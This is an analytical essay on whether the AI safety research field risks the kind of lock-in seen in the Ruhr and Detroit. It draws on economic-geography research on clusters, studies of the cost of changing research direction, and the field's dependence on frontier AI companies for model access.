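# Is the AI Safety Field Like the Ruhr or Detroit? Limits of the Declining-Industrial-Cluster Comparison

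## The comparison and the Ruhr and Detroit cases behind it

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most full-time AI safety researchers live in or near the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and a handful of donors pay for much of the work done outside the AI companies. Economic geographers call a similar concentration of firms in one industry, along with their suppliers and workers, an industrial cluster. Some clusters prosper for decades and then keep working in the same way long after it stops being profitable. The usual examples are the Ruhr in western Germany and Detroit in the US state of Michigan. The worry is that AI safety researchers could do the same, continuing to work on familiar questions with familiar methods after the danger has moved elsewhere.

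### Who works on AI safety

The AI safety field consists of the people and organizations working mainly to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, through technical research or policy work. It is small, with perhaps a thousand or so full-time people. Technical research divides into agendas, each with its own problem statement and methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model computes internally. Evaluations researchers test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could break into computer systems. Others look for training methods that get a model to do what its developers intend, or for monitoring that would catch a model that doesn't. People in policy draft rules and standards and advise governments.

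Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, run their own safety teams. Non-profits do much of the outside research. Two of the better known are METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood Research, both based in Berkeley. The British government employs researchers at its AI Security Institute in London, and universities employ many of the rest. The non-profits depend largely on grants, a large share of which come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025).

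Berkeley, San Francisco, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C. account for most of these jobs, with smaller groups in cities such as Boston, New York, Toronto and Singapore. Many employers require new staff to move to one of the main cities, or strongly prefer it. People from different organizations often share a building, such as Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London, which were set up for that purpose. The field clustered in the Bay Area because the AI companies and some of the early donors were already there, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organizations, moved west from Georgia. Coal seams drew steelmakers to the Ruhr in a roughly similar way, although companies and donors can move and coal seams can't.

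### The Ruhr

Before industrialization the Ruhr was mostly villages. From the middle of the nineteenth century mining companies sank deep shafts there, steelworks and power stations opened beside the mines, and the population grew tenfold in about seventy years, to some 3.8 million. According to Dahlbeck, Gärtner and colleagues (2022) in *Analysis of the historical structural change in the German hard coal mining*, a case study for the German Environment Agency, employment in German hard coal mines peaked in 1957 at about 600,000 people, roughly 500,000 of them in the Ruhr. In *Betterment without Airs* (2002), the historian Stefan Goch counted 488,941 people in 136 mines on 22 February 1958, the day the first Ruhr miners had their hours cut. Forty years later there were 13 mines and about 60,000 jobs. The last mine closed in December 2018.

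Outside shocks started the decline. Germany removed its import duties on oil, cheap coal arrived from the United States, and Ruhr coal, which well-paid miners dug from deep shafts, could not match either on price. The damage was clearest in home heating, where German mines' sales fell from 68.1 million tonnes in 1957 to 28.5 million in 1970 and 9.4 million in 1980. Rising productivity also removed jobs. A miner brought up about 1,600 kilograms per shift in 1957 and more than 7,200 in 2015, so mining the same amount of coal took less than a quarter of the shifts. Steel had its own crisis in 1974. Goch counts 219,000 jobs in the iron industry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains the Ruhr, in 1958, and 85,000 in 1994.

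*Socio-economic Analysis of North Rhine-Westphalia* (Bross and Walter, 2000) traces the first signs of the Ruhr's decline to the years between the world wars, and cites an argument that the region's main industries had reached the end of their life cycle by the 1940s. Post-war reconstruction and the Korean War then brought orders back for a while. When the coal crisis began in the late 1950s, governments mostly tried to keep the old industries going by subsidizing the mines, paying for modernization and protecting miners from dismissal. Until the mid-1980s, most of their programmes were meant to make coal and steel competitive again. According to Hospers, in *Breaking Out from Lock-In*, attempts to re-industrialize the region in the 1960s and 1970s largely failed. Things went better from the 1980s, when local actors began to build on the old industries' expertise, for instance in environmental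 technology.

The Ruhr fared better than the word "decline" suggests. Goch thinks it came through better than other old industrial regions, and his figures partly support him. By 2000, services employed 65.4% of its workers, slightly more than the 64.0% in reunified Germany, and nobody in the core workforce of mining or steel had been dismissed into unemployment. But the Ruhr's unemployment rate was 12.2%, against 8.1% for western Germany, which weakens his case. The population also fell, from 5.6 million in 1961 to 5.1 million in 2015, a modest loss compared with Detroit's.

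### Detroit

Detroit grew by making cars. Henry Ford began using a moving assembly line at his Highland Park plant in 1913, and Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and their parts makers turned the city into the centre of the world's car industry. The US Census Bureau counted 1,849,568 residents in 1950, the city's peak, and 639,111 in 2020. Its mid-2024 estimate was slightly higher, at about 645,700, a little over a third of the peak.

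Much of that loss had nothing to do with foreign competition. After the Second World War the carmakers built their new plants in the suburbs and in other states, where land was cheap. Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996) estimates that Detroit lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963. The city was already racially segregated, and white residents left for the suburbs in large numbers. By 1970 the population had fallen to about 1.5 million, while Japanese cars still made up only a few per cent of US sales.

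The outside shock came after that, when oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979 and buyers wanted small cars from companies that had made their money on large ones. Oil had hurt the Ruhr too, but there the problem was low prices. By 1980 Japanese makers held about a fifth of the US market. Ford and the car workers' union pressed for limits on imports, Congress guaranteed loans to Chrysler, and in 1981 Japan agreed to cap its car exports to the United States. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt anyway in 2009, as did the city of Detroit in 2013.

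Detroit's appeal for protection looks a lot like the Ruhr's. The emptying of the city mostly doesn't resemble what happened in the Ruhr, because the metropolitan area still has more than four million people and a good part of what Detroit lost moved only a few miles away. Detroit is therefore the weaker case for studying how a cluster hardens, and the comparison rests mostly on the Ruhr.

### Lock-in and its three kinds

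Economic geographers use the term lock-in for the hardened condition in which past choices make a change of direction so costly, or so hard to imagine, that it does not happen when it should. Lock-in differs from decline. Ruhr coal would have lost its market to oil under any management, but lock-in is supposed to explain why people in the region took decades to put their land, money and skills to other uses.

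The standard account comes from Gernot Grabher's chapter on the Ruhr, *The weakness of strong ties* (1993). As *Lock-in, resilience and path development in old industrial regions* (Valdaliso, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument, the region specialized more and more, and each step left it less able to cope with later shocks. Hassink's *What Distinguishes 'Good' from 'Bad' Industrial Agglomerations* (1997) quotes an earlier paper in which Grabher says that the Ruhr's old advantages, including close links between firms and solid political support, "turned into heavy obstacles to innovation". Grabher distinguished three kinds of lock-in.

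Functional lock-in arises from close ties between suppliers and customers that leave firms unable to serve anyone else. Many small Ruhr firms made parts for the coal and steel companies from blueprints that the customer supplied. A firm in that position needs no sales department, because it already knows its only buyer, and no research department, because the buyer does the designing. This is efficient as long as the buyer keeps ordering. When the orders dried up, these firms had no products of their own and no experience of finding customers. Bross and Walter add that many had depended entirely on the coal and steel companies.

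Cognitive lock-in is a shared view of the world that leads a group to misread warning signs. In Hassink's summary, the group typically mistakes a permanent change for a temporary slump. People in the Ruhr had some reason to expect another recovery, because demand had already come back with reconstruction and again with the Korean War. Bross and Walter blame these temporary booms for the long failure of the region's leaders to see that its economy needed a new direction.

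Political lock-in occurs when a coalition of firms, unions and officials defends the existing structure. In the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, members from all parties formed a "coal parliamentary group" that spoke for the mining industry from 1964 until it gradually fell apart in 2005. Mining companies refused to sell disused land to firms from other industries, which Dahlbeck and colleagues think held back diversification for a long time. The companies had a sensible motive, since a new employer next door might hire away their skilled workers. Town governments had little reason to object while the old industries paid most of the taxes.

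The kinds reinforce one another. Valdaliso and colleagues treat the cognitive and political ones as closely related, which makes sense because people who believe that coal will recover have an honest reason to lobby for it. Successful lobbying then keeps the mines open, which makes the belief look more accurate than it is.

### The hypothesis, and a test for it

People in the AI safety field sometimes remark that crowding into a few cities encourages groupthink. Brookings' *Building AI cities* suggests something similar about the technology industry as a whole, that its extreme geographic concentration may narrow the range of advances it makes. But nobody seems to have published a sustained comparison between AI safety and the old industrial regions, so it is best treated as an unattributed hypothesis. The strongest version would go something like this.

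Independent safety researchers need the frontier AI companies' models to study, and many hope to work at those companies, so they drift towards work that the companies can use. They read the same essays, enter through the same training programmes and eat lunch in the same buildings. As a result, they frame the problem in the same way, which determines which questions seem worth asking. Donors ask established researchers for advice on grants, and those researchers tend to see promise in work that resembles their own. If AI systems changed in a way that made the main research agendas irrelevant, the first signs would look like anomalies. Grants and papers would continue, and reviewers who share the framing would find the papers sound.

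This would be worse than the Ruhr in that the failure would be harder to see. A mine that cannot compete loses money, and the loss appears in its accounts even if a government covers it for decades. No similar record shows when a research agenda has stopped bearing on the danger, and the people best placed to notice are the ones who work on it.

The story is plausible, but it is easy to find a plausible analogy between two clusters of specialists, since almost any two will have something in common. Each part of the Ruhr's history is evidence about what may happen in AI safety only if the cause that produced the result in the Ruhr is also present in AI safety.

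The Ruhr's mines lost jobs because of cheaper fuel and better machinery. AI safety researchers do not sell a commodity that an importer can undercut, so the Ruhr's decline is no reason to expect the field to shrink.

Geographic concentration, which prompts the worry, is not a much better explanation of decline on its own. Hassink recounts AnnaLee Saxenian's comparison of two American electronics clusters, Silicon Valley and the Route 128 corridor near Boston. Both grew out of university research and military spending, and both ran into a crisis in the early 1980s. Silicon Valley recovered through a wave of new companies, whose founders could draw on dense personal networks and an open labour market. Route 128 did not recover. A few large, self-contained corporations dominated it, and new firms struggled to get market information and skills. *The Strength of Weak Lock-Ins* (Hassink 2007) found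 that a textile district near the Ruhr also renewed itself fairly well, with only weak lock-ins. Since some concentrated clusters harden and others don't, the cause must be something that only the hardened ones have.

Hassink listed candidate conditions in 2010, and Valdaliso and colleagues reproduce the list. The region depends on one industry for at least 30% of its manufacturing jobs. That industry needs a lot of capital, is hard to enter or leave, and consists of a few large firms with influential unions. The region's institutions revolve around the industry. Regional leaders can sway national industrial policy, and bodies above the national level, such as the European Union, also strongly influence it. Some of these conditions plainly have no counterpart in AI safety, which employs a tiny fraction of workers in the Bay Area or London. The field is much more likely to have institutions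 that revolve around its existing work.

If a cause found in the Ruhr is missing from the AI safety field, the Ruhr is not evidence on that point, but the field could still become rigid for some reason that no coal region experienced. The test also assumes that the causes in the Ruhr are known, which is open to doubt. Martin and Sunley complain in *Path Dependence and Regional Economic Evolution* that geographers took up the idea of lock-in without properly examining the debate around it.

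## How strong the evidence is that lock-in caused the decline

Researchers have mostly studied lock-in by picking a region that declined and asking what held it back, which makes the idea hard to test. A region counts as locked in if it did not change direction when it should have, and often the only evidence that it should have is that it did badly afterwards. It is circular to call the Ruhr locked in because it declined and then use lock-in to explain the decline.

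### The selection problem

If most old industrial regions have tight links between firms, unions and officials, a geographer who studies only the regions that failed will find such links in most of them, even if the links have no effect on how a region copes with a shock. The geographer may then blame the links for the decline. To find out whether the links matter, someone would have to measure them before the shock, both in regions that later recovered and in regions that didn't.

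Strambach and Halkier (2013) report in *Reconceptualizing change* that geographers tend to infer lock-in from a few regions and lack systematic comparisons across regions and industries. Hassink noticed in 1997 that the concepts geographers used to explain successful clusters could not distinguish Silicon Valley from the Ruhr.

Geographers have used lock-in to explain both decline and success, so it isn't much help in predicting which regions will fail. When Baden-Württemberg, the prosperous German state that is home to Mercedes and Porsche, ran into an economic crisis at the start of the 1990s, researchers used Grabher's three kinds of lock-in to explain it, according to Strambach and Halkier. But *Cluster Life Cycles* (Menzel and Fornahl, 2007) lists the same state's industrial districts among the clusters that stay healthy for a long time. And when a region is doing very well, as Silicon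 Valley was, geographers have credited "positive" lock-in.

### Lock-in or lost demand

Regions also decline because people stop buying what they make. Cheap oil and rising productivity would have eliminated most of the Ruhr's mining jobs whatever the mine owners believed.

The Dutch government did in Limburg roughly what critics of the Ruhr's subsidies wish Germany had done. In 1965 it announced that it would close all the coal mines there, and the last one shut in 1974, 44 years before the last mine in the Ruhr. Limburg still had years of high unemployment. A quick exit evidently does not spare a region most of the hardship, although one case can't show how much of the Ruhr's trouble came from delay.

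For Detroit, the main rival explanation is that industries tend to spread out as they age. Menzel and Fornahl collect the evidence for this. American car making became more concentrated as it grew, then began to disperse in the 1940s as companies built plants away from crowded cities and closer to customers. Semiconductor making followed a similar pattern, with concentration peaking in the 1980s. In a comparison of 210 industries, Audretsch and Feldman found that firms in clusters produced more than their share of innovations while an industry was growing, but that firms outside clusters were more innovative later.

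The weakness of clustered firms late in an industry's life could still be a sign of lock-in. Audretsch and Feldman attribute it to congestion. Pouder and St. John, who also found this weakness, think managers in a cluster watch one another too closely and cling to the approach that once made them successful. Both explanations fit the pattern, so we can't use it to choose between them.

Lock-in is a claim about how slowly a region changes course, so a fair test would compare regions that lost their main market in similar ways and check whether the more tightly bound ones recovered more slowly.

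### Textiles in Westmünsterland

Hassink's 2007 study of Westmünsterland, a textile district near the Dutch border, comes closest to this. European textile makers were losing customers to cheaper imports in roughly the same decades that the Ruhr was losing them to oil. Hassink looked for Grabher's lock-ins in the district. He concluded that their weakness partly explained its fairly successful renewal, and that the renewal in turn kept them weak.

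This suggests that a region can lose much of its main industry without getting stuck, which is some evidence that lock-in is more than another word for decline. But if renewal weakens lock-in, a district might have weak lock-ins because it recovered for some unrelated reason. A study made after the recovery will struggle to tell whether weak lock-ins helped cause the recovery or resulted from it.

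Hassink stresses that textiles differ strongly from coal and steel. His 2010 list of conditions gives an idea of which differences matter, probably for the following reasons. Where one industry dominates, few people nearby know another trade. Owners keep running expensive plant that they can't sell, and newcomers stay away. When a few large firms and strong unions make up the industry, a small number of people can organize its defence, and regional leaders with influence on national policy can win subsidies for it. When institutions revolve around the industry, nobody has the job of preparing for anything else.

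A textile district meets fewer of these conditions. A weaving shed costs far less than a steelworks, and governments did not depend on cloth for energy as they did on coal.

The list rests on a small number of regions. The Ruhr and Westmünsterland differ on several of its items at once, so comparing them can't show whether capital, unions or politics made the difference. Hassink and his co-authors have also studied textiles in Daegu, South Korea, and shipbuilding in Germany and South Korea. Mossig and Schieber, in *Driving forces of cluster evolution*, compare two German packaging-machinery clusters, which at least holds the industry and the country constant. These designs are better than a single case study of a failed region, but it would take many more of them to sort out which conditions matter. The list is a reasonable set of things to check, but it is not a tested theory.

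### American cities near old mines

Glaeser, Kerr and Kerr (2013), in *Entrepreneurship and Urban Growth*, avoid the selection problem by studying 291 American metropolitan areas, whether they grew or shrank. They test an idea that the economist Benjamin Chinitz put forward in 1961 to explain why New York was doing better than Pittsburgh. New York's largest industry had been garment making, in which people could start a small firm cheaply. Pittsburgh was close to coal and iron ore, so it had steel, an industry in which very large plants have an advantage.

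Chinitz thought that the steel companies had left Pittsburgh with few people who knew how to start a business. Salaried executives were less likely to bring up children who founded firms, and running a small business carried little prestige. Banks in a city of large companies had less practice serving small ones. Large companies also made their own supplies or bought them from far away, so a new firm found few suppliers nearby.

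Metropolitan areas with larger workplaces in 1982 added jobs more slowly over the next twenty years, which fits his account. An average workplace size one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much the cities varied) was associated with growth 0.57 standard deviations slower. But founders are drawn to cities with good prospects, so those prospects could explain both the start-ups and the growth.

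To get around this, Glaeser and his co-authors needed an instrument, a variable that had affected the size of a city's workplaces long ago but had no other influence on its recent growth. They used mineral deposits known by 1900. They then tested whether cities grew differently depending on workplace size, using only the differences in size that the deposits predicted.

The study's measure was the number of mines within 500 miles of each city, or within 250 miles in a second version. Mines that far away could still matter to a city because rail freight was cheap by 1900, and the price of coal in American cities in the 1920s still depended on deposits hundreds of miles away. Having 2.7 times as many mines around a city predicted workplaces in 1982 that were more than 10% larger in mining, construction and manufacturing. It also predicted workplaces about 4% larger in trade, finance and services,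 where firms have no direct use for ore or coal.

Using the mines as the instrument, Glaeser and colleagues found that jobs grew 0.61 to 0.88 standard deviations faster between 1982 and 2002 where workplaces were one standard deviation smaller. Jobs grew 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations faster where the share of workers employed in start-ups was one standard deviation higher.

These results bear on lock-in because several checks count against lost demand as the explanation. The estimates were steadier for trade, finance and services than for mining, construction and manufacturing, where the damage should have been worst if dying mines and steelworks explained the slow growth. The estimates also held up in warm cities, which largely escaped the decline of the old industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest, and after adjusting for the growth expected from each city's mix of industries.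 Unions, which often spread from mines to other local employers, did not explain the result either, at least in the 214 cities with membership data.

Some of the checks are less reassuring. The most informative test covers service industries that sell to the whole country, since they depend least on local customers. In that test, the effect appeared when mines were counted within 500 miles of a city but not within 250 miles. The 500-mile estimates are also larger than those from the ordinary regression. This could be because the instrument removed noise from the data, or because mines slow a city's growth in some way unrelated to start-ups. The paper calls its conclusions tentative.

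The study also covers only part of what Grabher meant by lock-in. Glaeser and his co-authors did not measure shared beliefs or try to separate Chinitz's various channels, and Chinitz did not discuss politics. Slow growth is also a milder outcome than decline, and the average city in the sample gained 44% more jobs over the period. There is decent evidence that dominant large employers leave a region short of founders for generations, but the evidence for cognitive and political lock-in still consists mostly of case studies.

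### Whether lock-in is where regions end up

Geographers took the idea of lock-in from economists who study technology. In the economists' model of path dependence, early choices narrow later ones until a process settles into one state, where it stays until something from outside dislodges it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use long after typewriters fell out of use.

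Martin (2010), in *Rethinking Regional Path Dependence*, objects that this model fits few regions. The model assumes that an economy settles into an equilibrium, so geographers who use it end up explaining continuity and have little to say about change. The objection has force, because the borrowed model treats a regional economy too much like a keyboard. A keyboard layout can stay the same for a century, while firms in a region open, close and change their products every year. Even the Ruhr, the standard example of lock-in, broke out of it from the 1980s, according to Hospers.

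Others have questioned how geographers use the concept. Strambach and Halkier argue that every path keeps some "plasticity", meaning that people can put existing institutions to new uses without breaking away from them. Sydow, Lerch and Staber (2010), in *Planning for path dependence?*, studied a network of optics firms in Berlin and Brandenburg that were deliberately building self-reinforcing cooperation. They point out that the feedback that speeds a young cluster's growth can later trap it, and that most studies look only for the trap. They also complain that many researchers use path dependence as little more than a metaphor for history mattering.

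Martin's alternative has also been challenged. A reply titled *Options for Moving beyond the Canonical Model of Regional Path Dependence* questions his assumptions that a broad model is better than a restrictive one and that geographers are better off with a model of change than with one of continuity. This seems fair, since a model that allows for every outcome is no easier to test than one that always ends in lock-in. Still, the Ruhr's later history is enough to show that lock-in can be temporary.

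### The cluster life cycle

In Menzel and Fornahl's model, a cluster may harden as it ages. They describe each cluster by its size, counted in firms and employees, and by its heterogeneity, meaning how much the firms' knowledge and techniques differ for a cluster of that size. Size and heterogeneity can move in opposite directions.

An emerging cluster has a few small firms using many techniques, too different to help one another much. It starts to grow when enough firms gather around a common theme, often because employees leave to found companies in the same line of work. The firms then become more alike, because each time one learns from a neighbour it becomes a little more like that neighbour. Firms in the same place learn from one another more often than distant partners do, and they can learn from firms whose work would be too unfamiliar at a distance. Meanwhile, firms at the edge of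 the field close or leave.

At maturity, which Menzel and Fornahl call "sustainment", employment levels off. The cluster can stay in this state for a long time if newcomers and outside contacts bring in enough new knowledge to offset the firms' convergence. Otherwise the firms become too similar to learn anything from one another, and the cluster declines. Its firms may still innovate at a high rate, but only within their old line of work. They also still have close ties, which make them good at lobbying.

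Some evidence supports the convergence. Rigby and Essletzbichler, whose work Menzel and Fornahl cite, compared production techniques in three American industries. Plants in the same state tended to use similar techniques, while differences between states persisted. Surgical instruments, the youngest of the three industries, was the exception, apparently because regional differences had not had time to form.

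Clusters can move back to an earlier stage. Accordion makers in the Marche region of Italy took up electronics, using knowledge brought home by people who had lived in the United States, and American radio clusters moved into television. Menzel and Fornahl say that their model still needs a lot of testing. It leaves out most outside influences, such as globalization and legislation, so it can't be used to determine how much of any decline came from lost demand.

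Detroit is the model's example of how the growth stage ends. Around 1900, American companies were still selling steam, electric and petrol cars side by side. Many start-ups followed, then a shakeout that left the industry centred on Ford, General Motors and Chrysler decades before Japanese cars arrived in numbers. If the model is right, much of what made the companies slow to respond in the 1970s was already in place when Detroit looked like a great success. The mines study is consistent with this, since deposits that shaped firms around 1900 still predicted the size of workplaces in 1982.

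AI safety is growing, so it is probably more like Detroit around 1910 than Detroit in 1980. In the model, approaches become more alike during growth, and a rising number of researchers and organizations can easily hide this. The fact that AI safety isn't declining therefore doesn't show that it isn't locked in.

It does not show that lock-in is present, either. Some convergence is good for a young cluster, because people working on unrelated problems can't help one another much. Menzel and Fornahl advise policymakers to help an emerging cluster focus, and to worry about keeping it varied only after it has grown. At this stage, a field that will become locked in may have the same headcount as one that will stay flexible. A better indicator is whether newcomers start work that the incumbents would not have started. Menzel and Fornahl suggest using patents to track the variety of work in an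 industrial cluster, and the topics of published papers could serve the same purpose for AI safety.

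## Fixed plant, tied suppliers and reliance on the AI companies

Two conditions on Hassink's list, a need for a lot of capital and dominance by a few large firms, are fairly easy to check in AI safety.

### When an old plant keeps running

Expensive plant slows change because its owner has already paid for it. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter explained why an owner should keep an old plant running as long as its average variable cost is below the average total cost of a new one. Average variable cost is the spending per tonne on wages, fuel and materials, which stops if the plant shuts. Average total cost also includes the cost of building the plant, spread over the tonnes it will produce.

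Suppose an old steel mill costs 80 a tonne to run. A new mill would cost 60 a tonne to run, plus 30 a tonne to cover construction, so its steel would cost 90. The owner keeps the old mill and ignores what it cost to build, because closing it won't bring that money back. If steel sells for 85, the old mill takes in 5 a tonne more than it costs to run, while a new one would lose 5 a tonne. The owner should switch once the new mill's total cost falls below 80, for instance if better technology cuts its running cost to 45.

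The old mill is in trouble if someone else builds the new one anyway, perhaps in a growing country that needs more steel than it can make. The new mill's construction cost is then sunk too, and its owner can keep selling at prices just above 60, which the old mill can't match. Even if every owner in a region made the right decision, the region can end up with plant that nobody would now choose to build, surrounded by workers and suppliers who know only the old process.

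### What AI safety owns

AI safety organizations own almost nothing comparable to a steel mill. They spend most of their money on salaries, offices and computing, which they usually rent. A group that drops one research agenda can use the same desks and rented chips for the next. Biomedical laboratories are less flexible, since a single piece of their equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, according to Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020).

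Software is the field's closest equivalent to fixed plant. Building a good set of tests for AI models can take months of skilled work, but rerunning it costs little. By Salter's rule, an organization might reasonably keep using such tests after better ones became possible. The problem is milder than it is for mills, though, because software costs far less and AI coding tools are making it cheaper to write.

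The field also owns little plant because other organizations own the expensive equipment. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety researchers therefore have little plant to defend, but they often need permission to use equipment owned by others.

### The cost of changing direction

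Researchers' expertise is somewhat like fixed plant, since it takes years to acquire and loses value if they change subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, tried to measure this loss. For about 26 million papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in the previous three years. They scored each paper from 0, for the same mix of journals as before, to 1, for entirely different journals. They then checked how often papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

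About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5%, compared with about 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty for moving away from earlier work has grown over the past five decades.

People who change direction may differ from those who don't, perhaps because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled into new areas, such as those who had relied on work that was later retracted and those who turned to Covid-19. They found a penalty for these researchers too. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier draft raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and thought the draft neglected the benefits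 of pivoting.

*Become a better you* (2021) finds that the further scientists move from their original area, the more likely their later work is to have more impact than their earlier work. But scientists whose early papers did badly have both a reason to move and plenty of room to improve, which weakens this evidence. Career stage may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers, and more after that.

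The penalty for changing discipline appears even before people have established careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants from another discipline do worse in admissions to doctoral programmes. A letter from a recommender who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this penalty. Part of the difficulty of moving is therefore convincing strangers, which may be easier in a field where most people know one another. But those who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, so the evaluators' doubts had some basis.

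Myers took a different approach and asked how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. Most scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) propose their own topics. The NIH also runs competitions on topics that it chooses, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2–3 million for each. Myers scored how closely each scientist's publications matched each competition, then looked at who applied. In simplified form, his model is:

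Probability of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × prize money + δ × expected number of rivals

The last term accounts for the additional rivals that a larger prize attracts. Leaving it out would understate the influence of money. Dividing σ by φ gives the amount of money that makes up for a given loss of similarity.

Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. Myers estimated an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding would change a scientist's direction by about 1%. To move a scientist by one standard deviation, the NIH would have to offer roughly four times as much in expectation. The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. Even a standard deviation is a small move. Myers's example is a team that tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Every project he shows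 within one standard deviation of the team's average next step is still about viruses, such as a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that getting a scientist to change research direction by 30%, a common change in his data, costs about $4 million. That is more than any of the NIH's common grants. He also writes there that the change fades four to five years after a scientist wins. But in his 2023 lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, he writes that redirections persist, so it isn't clear whether a funder who pays for a change of direction gets a lasting one. One argument for paying, from the published abstract, is that targeted competitions may attract scientists productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

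### What this means for a safety researcher

Changing agendas within AI safety is usually a much smaller shift than the ones behind the worst of these numbers. An interpretability researcher who takes up evaluations can still use the same programming skills and much of what they know about how language models work. This shift might barely register on Hill's measure, since people in both agendas cite many of the same conferences and preprint sites. A machine learning researcher who takes up AI law makes a much bigger shift and should probably expect something closer to the full penalty.

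Hill and colleagues also measured citations, while a safety researcher presumably cares more about reducing danger. If we take their figures at face value, a researcher who makes the largest kind of move becomes about 3.4 times less likely to write a highly cited paper. The move is then worthwhile if a success on the new problem matters more than 3.4 times as much as a success on the old one, which is easily the case if the old agenda has stopped mattering. But the researcher loses standing while other people get most of the benefit, so researchers will probably switch less often than would be best for the field.

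Myers's estimates apply less well to AI safety. They include the cost of new equipment, which safety researchers mostly don't need. Scientists applying to the NIH can also turn down a targeted competition and propose something else. Many safety researchers on short grants have fewer places to apply, so their donors can probably redirect them for much less than $4 million.

Some reluctance to move is useful. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells now and one that might sell later. They put too little effort into the second because someone else may well have overtaken their work by the time there is demand for it. Difficulty in switching counteracts this by keeping some people in unfashionable areas. If every safety researcher could change agenda instantly and easily, a popular new idea could empty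 the rest of the field.

### Whether AI tools make it cheaper

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) claims that AI agents "lower the cost of working in an unfamiliar field". This is plausible, since an agent can explain unfamiliar terms, summarize a literature and write code in a style the researcher has never used. But the claim rests on argument, and the measured evidence is less clear.

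Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, studied 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the earlier trend. The distance between a paper's references and the author's recent ones, a measure close to Hill's, drifted down from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025.

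Language models may not have caused the change. Scientists whose papers show more signs of AI writing were already exploring more before 2022, although the gap has widened since. The end of the pandemic and changes in funding could also have contributed. The study measured how far scientists moved but didn't assess the quality of their work after the move, so it can't show that the penalty has shrunk.

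Advanced scientists account for most of the increase in distance, while the distance for junior scientists hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that advanced scientists have the expertise and freedom to use the tools for larger moves, while junior scientists feel pressure to specialize. If that's right, AI tools do less for people without a secure position, who make up much of the AI safety field.

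A study of scientific teams suggests that old habits limit what AI tools can do. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) used author contribution statements from about 117,000 papers to compare how teams divided tasks before and after the release of ChatGPT. Teams whose members had never worked together moved towards narrower roles with less overlap, while teams of long-standing collaborators changed much less. Most AI safety organizations are young, which is an advantage for now.

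AI tools probably help least with judgement. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 researchers who used AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and found that its output was hardest to verify when they needed it most. Someone new to a research agenda can get working code in an afternoon and still not know whether the result means anything. James Evans and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, also suggests that AI tools draw scientists towards established fields and away from new ideas.

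My best guess is that changing agenda becomes somewhat easier, mostly for people who already know enough to check the output.

### Suppliers with one customer

The Ruhr's parts makers depended on a few coal and steel companies for orders, which led to functional lock-in. Outside evaluators and safety non-profits also depend on a few large AI companies, mostly for access to models.

Much safety research needs only the public version of a company's model, which anyone can pay to use. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous before its release needs early access, preferably with the safeguards switched off, and interpretability researchers need the model's internals. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, concedes that the internals of the best models, along with saved copies from different stages of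 training, are mostly at the AI companies. Some developers publish their models' internals for anyone to download, but these open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so researchers who rely on them may miss behaviour that appears only in the strongest systems.

METR got deeper access, for example, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI let METR use the model before release, showed it the model's reasoning and answered questions about training. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR had no right to any of this access, and OpenAI could have offered less for the next model.

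METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Most of its funding comes from donations, some of them from people with ties to the industry. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still pay its staff, whereas a Ruhr parts maker that lost its steelworks could not. METR doesn't have to please a customer, but like a factory that gets its ore from a few mines, it has a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers.

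Other evaluators are closer to the Ruhr pattern. Irregular, an Israeli security company, sells testing to OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm like that could end up building only the tests its clients order.

The two sides also share people. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving largely funds. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Access also varies inside the companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Still, researchers who think they need an industry job have a reason not to annoy the companies they hope to join.

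The Ruhr's suppliers worked from their customers' blueprints and were ruined because they lost the ability to do anything else. There is little sign of this at METR, which designs its own tests. AI companies have even adopted one of its inventions, a measure of the length of task that a model can complete, and now quote it when describing their own models.

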